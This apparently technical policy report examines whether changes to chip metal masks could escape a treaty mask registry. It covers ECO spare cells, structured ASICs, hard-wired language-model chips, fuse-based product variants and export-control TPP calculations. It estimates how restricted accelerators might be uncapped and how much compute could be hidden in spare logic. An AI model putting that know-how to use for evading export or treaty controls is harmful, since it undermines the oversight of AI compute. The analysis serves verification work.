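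These percentages describe the extra delay from a repair, not the speed of the whole chip, and they leave out repairs that did not affect the chip's speed. The results also varied a lot from run to run. The 4% share of spare cells is high, since the same paper says that CPUs of the time had up to 1%. With a quarter as many evenly spaced spares, the average distance to the nearest one doubles, so repairs on a real chip would probably need longer wires. Chang, Markov and Bertacco expected placement to matter more on newer processes, where wires account for more of the delay.

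### Adding a whole block in metal

Bug fixes use a few gates, but Shah studied whether metal masks alone could add a new function of about 12,000 gates to a finished chip. The new block had one unit that multiplies and accumulates numbers, the basic operation of AI arithmetic, and another that calculates functions such as sines. He did the work with the Norwegian chip maker Nordic Semiconductor and assumed that the original chip had a reserved area full of metal-configurable filler.

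Shah reports that the ordinary repair software he used crashed when a change passed a certain size, so he laid out the new block as if it were a small chip of its own, made only of metal-configurable cells. He placed it over the reserved area, removed the filler underneath, and connected the block to the rest of the chip.

This works only if every transistor in the new block lands exactly on an existing one. Shah's first layout failed because the software placed the cells on the finer grid of ordinary standard cells. His second used only the wider grid of metal-configurable cells, and the software stopped with an error because it required some ordinary rows. The layout succeeded when he kept one ordinary row. He also had to fill every gap in the new block, because a gap would have removed transistors from the layout and changed the base-layer masks.

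To confirm the result, Shah compared the old and new layouts layer by layer. The polysilicon layer, which forms the transistors' gates, had no differences, while one metal layer had 536,685. An inspector could also use this kind of comparison to see which layers had changed without understanding the circuit.

The block used 60% more power and 75% more area than the same function in standard cells. Shah attributed part of the penalty to cells missing from his library, and estimated that a complete library would reduce the figures to 30% and 35%. These results come from design software, and Shah did not manufacture the chip. They still show that the penalty for a large metal-only change can be modest if designers reserve the space beforehand.

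### Why fabs hold wafers at the contact stage

A fab that expects a metal-only change can finish some wafers of a batch for testing and hold the rest once their transistors are made, so that a fix doesn't take the extra weeks needed to make new ones. If the fault turns out to be in the base layers, the held wafers are worthless.

The best stage at which to hold wafers depends on the kind of spare logic. Synopsys, which sells libraries of metal-configurable cells, says that wafers "held at contact" can be finished quickly. Wafers with these cells can't safely be held any later, because the contacts are the first layer in which an unwired cell differs from a working gate. Spare cells already have their contacts, and wally1 notes that they let engineers avoid changes to the first metal layer and everything below it. Wafers meant only for spare-cell repairs could therefore be held at a later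 stage and reach customers sooner, but their metal-configurable cells could no longer be used.

Correale (2019), in the patent application *Engineering Change Order (ECO) Cell Architecture and Implementation*, tries to ease this trade-off with a generic cell whose function is not set until the layers between the transistors and the main wiring are made. A change would then need new masks for only one or two levels.

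Some chip makers also separate the base layers from the metal layers when making a chip for the first time. Jiang and Chang explain that a design team can freeze the base layers and let the fab start on them while the routing is unfinished, which shortens the time to first silicon. Petit and Challier mention an automotive chip on a 65-nanometre process whose designers found a timing fault after handing over the base layers and fixed it with metal-configurable cells. In such projects the fab receives the mask set in two parts, so a registry that required a complete set before production began would either delay the chip or need an exception.

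### How large a metal-only change can be

The size of the reserve sets a ceiling on any change. The published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Source | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chang, Markov and Bertacco | Spare cells in CPUs around 2008 | Up to 1% |
| Chang, Jiang and Chang | Chip area for ordinary spare cells | 2–5% |
| Chang, Jiang and Chang | Chip area for metal-configurable cells in five industrial designs | 0.5–1% |
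| Petit and Challier | Core area covered by metal-configurable cells in one 40-nanometre subsystem | 11.6% |
| Petit and Challier | The part of that area in clusters large enough for any cell | 6.87% |

Chang, Jiang and Chang attribute the low figure for metal-configurable cells to their flexibility, since a smaller reserve can cover the same range of repairs. The 40-nanometre subsystem has a much larger share because its designers filled half of the free space with these cells, though about two-fifths of them lay in clusters too small to hold every type of gate. None of the figures comes from an AI accelerator or a process newer than 40 nanometres, so they are a rough guide to what a current accelerator contains.

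Actual changes are usually much smaller than the reserve. Petit and Challier describe a replacement module with 25 logic gates and six flip-flops on another 65-nanometre automotive chip. They say traditional changes amount to 3–4% of a design. For larger changes, they recommend building part of the first version from metal-configurable cells. A later version can then reuse those cells, along with any standard cells it no longer needs.

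Petit and Challier tested this method on an encryption block of 50,000 gates, with 80% standard cells and 20% metal-configurable cells. Altering one step of the encryption changed 10% of the design's function. Standard cells from the first version supplied only 15% of the patch, so most of it came from metal-configurable cells. Petit and Challier consider the method suitable for changes of up to "few tens percent". Beyond that, they say, the job no longer counts as an ECO, and designers should consider a chip made entirely of metal-configurable cells.

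If a die has 10 billion transistors in ordinary logic, a 1% reserve is about 100 million transistors, far more than Shah's block needed. But filler sits in small gaps all over the die, and connecting it into one large, fast unit would take many long wires through layers that are already crowded. Shah avoided this problem by assuming one continuous reserved area.

Even a small repair can be impossible in a crowded part of the chip. Siemens' *A cure for ECO headaches* explains that a dense region may have no filler nearby, so the software has to pick distant cells and route long detours to reach them. Siemens' layout program searches only within a set distance and does not make changes that would break the timing. Wadhwa and Gupta warn that if one part of a chip lacks the right spare cells, every layer may have to change.

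*ECOLogic* (2025) describes spare cells and metal-configurable cells as inadequate for complex or frequent updates. It proposes building into the chip a small area of field-programmable logic that the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. Reconfiguring this logic would need no new masks, so a mask registry would not record the change.

For a chip without such an area, engineers have fewer choices when a metal-only change fails. They can drop the faulty function, as Shah notes, or accept a slower chip. If neither option works, they move the transistors in the layout and order a full respin.

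## How are several products made from one set of base layers?

A metal-only repair depends on a small reserve of unused transistors. If a chip maker leaves nearly all the transistors uncommitted, the same base layers can become many different products, each needing only its own wiring masks. Chip makers have sold such chips since the 1970s. Two recent AI designs apply the idea on a much larger scale by storing a language model in the wiring. Makers can also make several products from one complete mask set without changing any masks.

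### Gate arrays and structured ASICs

A gate array is a chip whose base layers form a regular grid of identical transistors. The fab makes these wafers in bulk, stops before the wiring and keeps them in stock. A customer orders a few masks for the wiring that joins the transistors into gates and the gates into a circuit. Customers share the cost of the base-layer masks, and each gets chips within weeks because the fab has already done most of the work. In 1981, a gate array from the British firm Ferranti replaced 18 of the chips in Sinclair's ZX80 home computer, and the new model, the ZX81, was much cheaper to build.

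Early gate arrays left empty channels between the rows of transistors for wires. Later sea-of-gates arrays covered the whole die with transistors and ran the wires over unused ones. Liu and colleagues cite the sea-of-gates arrays of the 1990s as a forerunner of their hard-wired AI chip, which is discussed below.

A common base wastes silicon. A standard-cell designer can give each transistor the size it needs, but a gate array has only one or two sizes. Arrays also come in a limited range of capacities, so a customer's circuit rarely fills one. The waste is greatest for memory, because a memory cell built from general-purpose transistors takes up several times the area of a custom-designed one.

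Metal-configurable cells are essentially gate-array cells placed among standard ones, so Shah's thesis gives an idea of their penalty for logic. He found that gate-array cells needed 75% more area, which means an 800 mm² die made only of them could hold as much logic as a standard-cell die of about 460 mm². At the 35% penalty he expected from a complete library, the equivalent would be about 590 mm². Each gate would also be about 20% slower. The penalties might be larger on a real chip of that size, since Shah's block was small.

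Structured ASICs reduce this waste. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for one job. In a structured ASIC, the common base already contains finished memory blocks, clock wiring, input/output circuits and small tiles of logic, and the customer's masks define the connections between them. Several firms introduced such chips in the early 2000s, when mask sets were becoming much more expensive. One of these firms, eASIC, needed only a single custom layer of vias per design. Intel bought the company in 2018.

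Structured ASICs never took much of the market. Customers who needed few chips could use FPGAs, and customers who needed millions could afford a full mask set. A language model is a better fit for a shared base because its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed once training ends, and a chip that runs the model repeats the same few operations with them.

### A language model in two metal layers

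Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, announced a chip of this kind in February 2026. The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. An ordinary accelerator stores the weights in memory and fetches them for every word it generates, which uses much of its time and power. The HC1 has the weights built into its wiring. According to *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), Taalas borrowed ideas from the structured ASICs of the early 2000s.

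According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, the HC1 has 53 billion transistors on an 815 mm² die, which TSMC makes on N6, its 6-nanometre process. That area is close to the largest that a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia's A100, a general-purpose accelerator from 2020, has almost the same figures, with 54 billion transistors on 826 mm² in TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Die size and transistor count therefore don't show that the HC1 can run only a single model.

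The weights are stored in a mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are set by the pattern of a mask. In the simplest kind, a connection at a point on a grid represents a 1 and a missing connection represents a 0. Taalas has not published how its version works. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it. If so, 8 billion weights would need only about 15% of the HC1's transistors. Many of the others are probably in its SRAM, the fast rewritable memory found on most processors.

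The SRAM gives the chip some flexibility. It holds the model's working data for the current conversation and can also hold low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Two HC1 chips made from the same masks can therefore give different answers if their owners have loaded different adapters.

The hard-wired weights were also a compromise. Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the first chips mix three-bit and six-bit weights and give somewhat worse answers than the same model on a GPU. Taalas measured about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user. Bajic puts this at nearly ten times the speed of the best competing system, for a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. A card with one HC1 draws about 200 watts.

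Taalas changes two metal layers to put another model on the chip. It prepares the rest of the chip, roughly 100 layers, in advance, according to the trade site SemiMedia. The company can turn a model's weights into working cards in two months, while Bajic estimates about six months for a large general-purpose processor such as Nvidia's Blackwell. A fab needs about ten weeks just to process a 5-nanometre wafer from bare silicon, so Taalas almost certainly starts from partly processed wafers held in stock.

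The two masks should be cheap. If each layer needs one mask and an ordinary mask costs about $0.23 million, as Liu and colleagues' 5-nanometre figures imply, the pair would cost about half a million dollars. Even if both were EUV masks, they would cost under $3 million. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Taalas spent only $30 million in total on its first product, very little for a chip with 53 billion transistors. Paresh Kharya, who runs product management at Taalas, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as ordering a reasonable quantity of chips for it.

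These two masks contain the model. Its eight billion weights, at three bits or more each, take up at least 3 gigabytes, all of which has to be in the pattern of the custom layers. This matters little for Llama, which anyone can download. But The Next Platform suggests that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might order chips for their own models, and anyone who copied the mask data for such a chip would have a copy of a secret model. A registry that collected full mask data would have to protect some of the most valuable files in the industry, as well as chip designers' trade secrets.

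Larger models need more chips and therefore more masks. Taalas expects its next-generation chip, the HC2, to hold up to 20 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need 50 of these chips, each with a different part of the model in its wiring. All 50 would share the same base layers, but if the HC2 also changes two layers per chip, the model would need 100 masks of its own. Every new version of the model would need another 100.

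Taalas planned to have a mid-sized reasoning model, still on the HC1 base, in its laboratory in spring 2026 and to put a leading model on the HC2 by winter. Neither seems to have shipped yet. On 6 August, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas. AMD plans to add the technology to its accelerator line and to develop systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs, its main AI chips. 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that the purchase closed on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions.

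One of the two largest sellers of AI GPUs now owns the technique. Mask changes of this kind could become routine, each tied to the release of an AI model rather than to a bug or a new hardware product.

### Sixteen chips with 60 masks in common

In 2025, Liu and colleagues, a group led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed their 16 chips for a much larger model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B, which has about 120 billion weights. Unlike Taalas, they published how the wiring stores a weight.

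The obvious way to hard-wire a model is to build a small circuit for each weight that multiplies its input by that weight, but the cost seemed to rule this out. At 5 nanometres, GPT-oss would need about 176,000 mm² of such circuits, which would fill more than 200 of the largest dies a fab can print. Each die would hold different weights and so need its own mask set. At about $30 million per set, the masks alone would cost $6 billion.

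#### How a wire multiplies

A language model consists mostly of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies a list of input numbers by its weights and adds up the results. A typical neuron in GPT-oss has 2,880 inputs, so the obvious design needs 2,880 multiplying circuits per neuron.

Each weight has only four bits, however, so it can take only 16 values. Many of a neuron's inputs therefore have the same weight, and the chip can add those inputs together first and multiply once. Liu and colleagues divide each neuron into 16 regions, one for each weight value, and the chip sends each input to the region for its weight. Each region adds its inputs and multiplies the total by its fixed weight value, and the neuron then adds the 16 results.

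Suppose a neuron has the inputs 5, 2, 7 and 1, with weights of 2, 3, 2 and 3. The ordinary method needs four multiplications:

2×5 + 3×2 + 2×7 + 3×1 = 33

The hard-wired neuron sends the 5 and the 7 to the region for weight 2, and the 2 and the 1 to the region for weight 3. It then needs only two multiplications:

2×(5+7) + 3×(2+1) = 33

To change the last weight from 3 to 2, a designer moves one wire so that the last input goes to the other region. The result becomes 2×(5+7+1) + 3×2 = 32, which is correct for the new weight. The transistors stay the same because the weight is set by where the wire ends.

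The additions can be simple too. The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest, so a region only has to count how many of its wires carry a 1 at each step. For the inputs 5, 7 and 1, which are 101, 111 and 001 in binary, it counts three ones, then one, then two. A 1 at each step is worth twice as much as a 1 at the step before, so the sum is 3 + 2×1 + 4×2 = 13.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods by laying out one block of 1,024 by 128 weights. Their wired version took 95% of the area that SRAM would need to store the same weights, without any circuits to multiply by them. The version with a separate circuit for each weight took 14.3 times that SRAM area.

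#### Why most of the masks are the same

The regions, counters and multipliers are the same for every neuron, whatever its weights, so Liu and colleagues can draw one group of neurons, copy it across the die and use the result for all 16 chips. The inputs and the counters' connections run up through the lower wiring and stop at the seventh metal level. Wiring on levels 8 to 11 connects each input to the right region, and only this wiring differs between chips.

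A common base has to work for any set of weights, which takes some extra area. The designers could not know in advance how many inputs each region would receive, because one model might give 1,000 of a neuron's inputs the same weight and another only 50. They therefore split the counters into slices that take 32 inputs each and let the upper wiring assign slices to regions.

Each neuron has 106 slices, enough for 3,392 inputs, although it receives only 2,880. It needs the extra slices because each of its 16 regions may fill only part of its last slice. In the worst case, every region leaves 31 places empty, 496 in total, and the neuron needs 3,376 places. The flexible base therefore has about 18% more counting capacity than the inputs use. This overhead is smaller than Shah's for general logic because the base has to support only one kind of circuit.

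These upper levels are coarse enough for older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, so the 60 masks that the chips share include all the EUV masks.

| What the mask shop makes | Number of masks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| A full set for each of the 16 chips | 1,120 | $480 million |
| 60 shared masks, plus 10 for each chip | 220 | $65 million |
| New weights on the same base | 160 | $37 million |

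The 60 shared masks cost about $28 million (the second-to-last row minus the last), and the 10 that differ cost $2.3 million per chip. The average shared mask therefore costs about twice as much as the average model-specific one. Liu and colleagues estimate that the first version of the system would cost $184 million to develop and make, including wafers, design tools, testing and packaging.

They also estimated development costs for other models, from $38 million for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 to $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. The Llama estimate is close to the $30 million that Taalas spent hard-wiring a model of the same size, though the two sums cover different things and Taalas used an older process.

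#### How far to trust the estimate

Nobody has made these chips. Liu and colleagues designed the circuits, laid them out with commercial software for a 5-nanometre process and calculated the area, speed and power from the layout. The upper wiring fitted without overcrowding, and the design ran at 1 GHz in simulation and passed the standard checks that precede tape-out. Each chip would cover 827 mm² and draw 308 watts. The neurons would take up 69% of the area but use a quarter of the power, because GPT-oss uses only a few of its 128 specialised sub-networks for each token.

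The area is believable, since the Chinese design would hold about 9 million weights per square millimetre of die and Taalas's HC1 already holds about 10 million. The Chinese design would use a newer process but give more of the die to other functions.

The speed comparison is weaker. Liu and colleagues estimate that the 16 chips would generate almost 250,000 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as one H100 running the same model. However, their H100 produced only 45 tokens per second, which looks more like the speed for one user than the total for a GPU serving many. The 16 chips would reach their total by handling up to 216 requests at once, or about 1,160 tokens per second per request. The advantage for a single user would then be about 26-fold.

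Production could also cause problems that a layout does not reveal. A flaw in a hard-wired chip may destroy some of the model's weights, whereas a flaw in a GPU may disable one of its many identical processing blocks. Liu and colleagues leave to future work the extra circuits and error correction that would raise the yield. They also defer changes to the model's structure, such as a different number of layers, so the cheap update works only for new weights in a model of the same shape.

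In a registry, this system would be one product with 16 mask sets, each sharing 60 masks with the others. A yearly weight update would add 160 masks, but every chip would still have the same number of transistors and do the same amount of arithmetic. The new masks would be a sign that the owner had changed its model, which might or might not be relevant to a treaty. Whether new wiring could turn a harmless chip into an accelerator depends on what the base layers already contain, which the next section covers.

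### Variants that need no new mask

Chip makers also sell different products from identical masks. They can switch off parts of a finished die, sort dies by quality, or combine the same die with different memory or other chips.

#### Disabled blocks and fuses

Large accelerators consist of many copies of the same processing block, and makers usually put more copies on the die than they promise customers. Each compute die in AMD's MI300X accelerator, for example, has 40 blocks, which AMD calls compute units, but only 38 are active. If a particle of dust ruins one block, the maker switches it off and sells the die with the others working.

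Accepting dies with a few faulty blocks greatly increases the number that a maker can sell. If each of 40 blocks had a 98% chance of working and faults occurred independently, all 40 would work on only about 45% of dies, but at least 38 would work on about 95%. These numbers are invented, and faults elsewhere on the die would also reduce the yield, but the example shows why almost no maker of large chips insists on perfect dies.

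The maker usually records its choice in fuses, which are tiny links built into the chip. Test equipment blows selected fuses with a pulse of current, and the chip reads the pattern each time it starts up. A blown fuse cannot be restored, so one die can permanently become a product with 38 active blocks while its neighbour on the wafer becomes a cheaper product with 30. Fuses can also limit the clock speed or the data rate of the links between chips, or turn off support for certain number formats.

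A maker may disable blocks that work, for instance if customers want more of the cheaper version than the faulty dies can supply. Some makers disable blocks with firmware, the software built into a device, instead of fuses, and firmware limits can be easier to remove. In 2009, owners of some three-core AMD Phenom II processors found that a setting on their computer's main circuit board switched the fourth core back on. The extra core worked on some chips and was faulty on others.

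#### Speed grades

Dies from the same wafer also differ slightly in speed and power consumption, because the fab cannot make every transistor exactly alike. The chipmaker tests each die and sorts it into a grade, which is called binning. The fastest dies may go into an expensive product with a high clock speed, and the others into a slower product or one with a lower power limit. The chipmaker can change the boundaries between grades whenever demand or yield changes, without telling the fab.

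This matters for a registry that counts computing capacity, because the number of wafers does not determine the number of operations per second. A die with 30 of its 40 blocks active and a 10% lower clock speed has about two-thirds of the peak computing rate of one with all 40 blocks at full speed, but both would have the same registry entry.

#### Different memory and packaging

Makers can also vary a product at the packaging stage. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory comes on separate stacks of chips, so the maker can choose the number and capacity of the stacks. AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory. Its successor, the MI325X, has the same number of compute units but 256 gigabytes of faster memory, which helps with large models.

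AMD also mixes different kinds of die. The MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four larger dies that handle communication. The MI300A, a related product for scientific computing, uses six of the same compute dies and replaces the other two with CPU dies. A registry entry for the compute die would cover both products but would not show how many of the dies ended up in each.

Hard-wired chips can vary in this way too. Liu and colleagues pair each of their chips with high-bandwidth memory, and AMD intends to combine Taalas's technology with its GPUs. If a maker sold a GPU both with and without a hard-wired companion chip, both products would use the same GPU masks.

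#### An accelerator for the Chinese market

Choices made after fabrication matter most when they affect whether a chip can legally be exported. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China, and American chip makers have responded with weaker versions for that market. One example is AMD's Instinct MI308, a reduced version of its MI300 accelerators, which has required an American licence for export to China since April 2025. AMD (2025) reports no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025.

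You can't tell from a product name like MI308 how the maker cut down the chip's capabilities. AMD could make such a version by taping out a new die, which would need new masks. It could also keep the existing masks and blow fuses on the die, fit less memory, or slow the links between chips, which matters when thousands of them are used to train one model.

If a maker chose any of the other methods, a mask registry would list the export version and the unrestricted version as the same chip, even though they would differ in the properties that the export rules depend on. The registry could show which design the fab had printed and how many wafers it had used, but not how many of the dies were for export, how much slower those dies were, or whether their limits were in permanent fuses or in firmware that someone might later replace.

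The registry would list new masks each time Taalas put another model on the HC1, although the chip's computing rate would stay about the same. But the export version of a GPU could have a much lower computing rate than the original without any new masks.

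## Could a few new masks turn a declared product into an undeclared accelerator?

The answer depends on what the base layers already contain, since new wiring cannot add transistors. New masks also affect only wafers that the fab has not finished, so they cannot convert chips already sold.

Base layers fall into four groups:

| Base layers | What new wiring can add | What it cannot add | What the base layers show in advance |
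|---|---|---|---|
| A full accelerator with some parts unconnected | The unconnected parts, up to the die's full speed | Anything beyond the full design | Many identical compute blocks, and circuits for high-bandwidth memory |
| A chip that holds a language model in its wiring | Another model of the same shape | Room for more weights, or the ability to train a model | A large, regular array built to hold weights |
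| A gate array or structured ASIC | Almost any circuit that fits, including an accelerator | Fast memory links, if the base has none | Uncommitted transistors or logic tiles over most of the die |
| An ordinary processor, phone chip or network chip | Repairs and small functions | Very probably a useful accelerator | Scattered filler, often 1% of the die or less |

### How to measure an accelerator

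US export rules measure a chip's computing rate as Total Processing Performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026), who studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result is used. The formula excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros in the data.

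Nvidia's H100 can do about 494.5 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified US chip controls in October 2023 and sorts chips into two tiers. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the upper tier covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The H100 has a die area of 814 mm² and a performance density of about 19.

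US rules also apply TPP to whole data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for chips they know will go to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The 2025 draft treaty is much stricter, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, or about 253,000 TPP, outside monitored facilities.

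TPP measures only arithmetic, so a chip with a high TPP may still be useless for AI if it cannot get data to its multipliers fast enough.

### An accelerator with parts left unconnected

A chip with unconnected blocks is the easiest base to convert, because the designer has already placed every transistor and checked that the full version works. New wiring could connect those blocks and let the chip reach its full speed.

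After the first US export controls in 2022, Nvidia launched two limited accelerators for China, the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside them as basically identical to those in the A100 and H100. Nvidia reduced the data rate of the links between chips in both products and cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers. The US government tightened its rules in 2023 and banned exports of both to China.

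Nvidia then made a weaker chip for China, the H20. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering AI computing power, reports that the H20 has 41% fewer compute units than the H100 and performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H20's TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. The missing units alone should leave it with 59% of the H100's speed, so Nvidia must also have limited the remaining units to roughly a quarter of their normal rate.

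The H20 falls just under the export limits. The lower tier of the rules starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. On an 814 mm² die, the H20's density would be 2.9.

Nvidia has not fully explained publicly how it made these reductions. If the H20 has the same base layers as the H100, those layers could support a TPP 6.7 times the H20's. If the limits are in the wiring, new masks could remove them. If they are in fuses, the maker could leave the fuses intact on the next batch of dies.

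A reviewer with the base-layer data could count the compute blocks, which appear as large repeated patterns, and multiply by the full rate of one block, without knowing which blocks the wiring connects. The die's edges would also show the circuits for high-bandwidth memory. As with AMD's accelerators, the count would not distinguish products that differ only in their memory. The H100 and the H200 contain the same GH100 logic die, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report.

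### A chip with the model in its wiring

New masks can adapt Taalas's HC1, or the 16-chip system that Liu and colleagues designed, to run another model of the same shape. They can't turn either into a general-purpose accelerator, because the arithmetic circuits take the weights from wires rather than from memory. Neither can train a new model, apart from the small adapters that the HC1 keeps in its rewritable memory.

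TPP is a poor guide to these chips. Rewiring a chip for a different model hardly changes its TPP, so TPP cannot separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. At its measured speed, the HC1 does about 136 trillion multiply-accumulates per second (8 billion weights × 17,000 tokens per second). With weights of three to six bits, that gives a TPP of roughly 800 to 1,600. An H100's TPP is at least ten times as high, yet the HC1 runs its one model far faster for a single user.

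The new model might matter under a treaty even if the hardware is no faster. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A hard-wired chip could run a model trained in breach of those limits. The base layers would show how many weights the chip can hold, but identifying the model would require the wiring masks.

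### Gate arrays and structured ASICs

The first product made from a gate array is almost no guide to what else the base could become, and structured ASICs are similar. Shah gives the example of HardCopy, a structured ASIC from the chip maker Altera. Customers tested a design on an FPGA, and Altera then moved it to HardCopy for production. Infineon, a German chip maker, used HardCopy to produce several versions of its designs for different customers.

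The new circuit has to fit within the configurable area, which on these chips is most of the die. Shah's measurements give a rough idea of what an accelerator would lose. If someone redrew the H100 in gate-array cells on a die of the same size, the 75% area penalty would leave room for about 57% of its circuits, and each gate would be about 20% slower. The TPP would be:

15,824 ÷ 1.75 × 0.8 ≈ 7,200

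That is a little under half an H100's TPP and well above the US threshold of 4,800. At the 35% penalty Shah expected from a complete cell library, the TPP would be about 9,400. Both figures are optimistic for a plain gate array, because its area penalty is much larger for memory than for logic. A structured ASIC with plenty of finished memory would come closer to them.

New wiring could give the chip high-bandwidth memory only if the base already had the circuits to drive it. A reviewer would therefore want to know how much of the base is uncommitted, how much finished memory it has and what kinds of memory it can connect to. All of this is visible before anyone designs a product for the base.

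### How much could an ordinary chip's spare logic do?

An ordinary processor, phone chip or network chip has only a small reserve for repairs. The largest accelerator that could fit in this reserve is:

TPP = 2 × (A × s × d ÷ t) × f × 16 ÷ 10¹²

Here A is the die area, s is the share of that area covered by metal-configurable cells, d is the number of usable transistors per square millimetre, t is the number of transistors in one 16-bit multiply-accumulate unit, and f is the clock rate in cycles per second. The part in brackets is the number of units that fit, and each unit does one operation per cycle.

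**Die area (A).** A phone chip measures about 100 mm². The largest processors and network chips are around 800 mm².

**Share of configurable cells (s).** Chang, Jiang and Chang found 0.5–1% in five industrial designs. The calculation uses 1%.

**Usable density (d)** is about 79 million transistors per square millimetre. This is Liu and colleagues' figure of 138 million for a dense 5-nanometre process, divided by 1.75 for Shah's area penalty.

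**Transistors per unit (t).** A textbook 16-bit multiplier contains 256 AND gates with six transistors each and about 240 one-bit adders with 28 each. A 40-bit running total needs another 40 adders and 40 storage cells of about 24 transistors each. The sum is about 10,300, rounded to 10,000 in the calculation. A more compact design might need about half as many.

**Clock rate (f).** Liu and colleagues' 5-nanometre design ran at 1 GHz in simulation, and the calculation uses the same rate.

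For the 800 mm² chip, a 1% reserve covers 8 mm² and contains about 630 million usable transistors, enough for 63,000 units. Together, these units do 63 trillion operations per second at 1 GHz, which gives a TPP of 2 × 63 × 16, or about 2,000.

The second pair of rows in this table uses a larger share, the 6.87% that Petit and Challier reported for one subsystem.

| Chip | Configurable share | 16-bit units that fit | TPP | Compared with an H100 |
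|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 100 mm² | 1% | 7,900 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Large chip, 800 mm² | 1% | 63,000 | 2,000 | 13% |
| Phone chip, 100 mm² | 6.87% | 54,000 | 1,700 | 11% |
| Large chip, 800 mm² | 6.87% | 433,000 | 13,900 | 88% |

The transistor count therefore does not rule out an accelerator. At 1 GHz, 494,500 of these units would match the H100's peak rate using only about 5 billion transistors, while the H100 has 80 billion. Most of an accelerator consists of memory, control circuits and the connections that move data, so counting only multipliers greatly understates the difficulty.

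Lower precision raises the ceiling further. The size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the bit length, while TPP grows only in proportion to it. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that a general 4-bit unit needs about 400 transistors. If the 1% reserve of the large chip contained only 4-bit units, its TPP would be about 12,000, three-quarters of an H100's. The effect is milder in real accelerators. IFP reports that Nvidia's B300 does three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits.

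Even at the 16-bit figure of 2,000 TPP, 1,000 converted chips could do 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about three months if they could run at full speed. A fab can get 1,000 dies of this size from fewer than 20 wafers.

The formula also assumes that the declared product keeps working. A party willing to sacrifice the product could try to rewire its ordinary logic gates as well. If those gates fill half the die, they have about 50 times the area of a 1% reserve. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a conversion. In Petit and Challier's encryption block, however, the old standard cells could supply only 15% of a patch, which suggests that a conversion would work poorly. An existing chip's gates are placed and proportioned for its original circuit, and a large array of multipliers needs a quite different placement and mix.

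#### Wiring

Scattered filler is the biggest obstacle. One 16-bit unit needs about 127 square micrometres of metal-configurable cells. If filler covers 1% of the die, those cells would be spread over about 12,700 square micrometres, a square 113 micrometres on each side. The same unit in ordinary standard cells would fit in a square of about 8.5 micrometres on each side, so the average wire in the filler version would be roughly 13 times as long.

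Chang, Markov and Bertacco considered only gates within 40 micrometres of the signal they wanted to repair, because longer wires would cause too much delay. The useful distance is probably shorter on current processes than on their 180-nanometre one. They also warned that a large change to a circuit's function can make a metal-only fix "difficult or even impossible", and left such changes out of their study.

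Long wires also use more power and slow the clock, and TPP falls in proportion to clock speed. At 200 MHz, the large chip's TPP would fall from 2,000 to 400.

This obstacle disappears if the reserve is in one piece, as Shah assumed for his block. A reviewer may therefore learn more from the reserve's layout than from its total size.

#### On-chip memory

Multipliers need storage for the numbers they work on. Metal-configurable cells are an especially inefficient way to provide it, because a storage cell needs several times as many tiles as a simple gate. At about 24 transistors per bit, the large chip's entire 1% reserve would hold about 3 megabytes, compared with 60 megabytes in the H20's second-level cache, and would leave no room for multipliers.

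A converted chip would have to use the memory already in its base. Some large chips have plenty, such as network chips, which can hold more than 100 megabytes of data waiting to be sent on. But the base layers fix the position of each memory block and the number of bits it can deliver per cycle. If each of the 63,000 units needed a new 16-bit number every cycle, the memory would have to deliver 126 terabytes per second. Accelerators avoid much of this traffic by passing each number along a row of neighbouring multipliers, which is hard to arrange when the multipliers are scattered over the die.

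#### Data from outside the chip

The weights of a large model do not fit on a normal chip, so the chip must read them from external memory. The H20 can read 4 terabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory. An ordinary chip without such memory might rely on PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. According to Nvidia, the fifth-generation PCIe connection on the H100 carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, about one-sixtieth of the H20's memory bandwidth.

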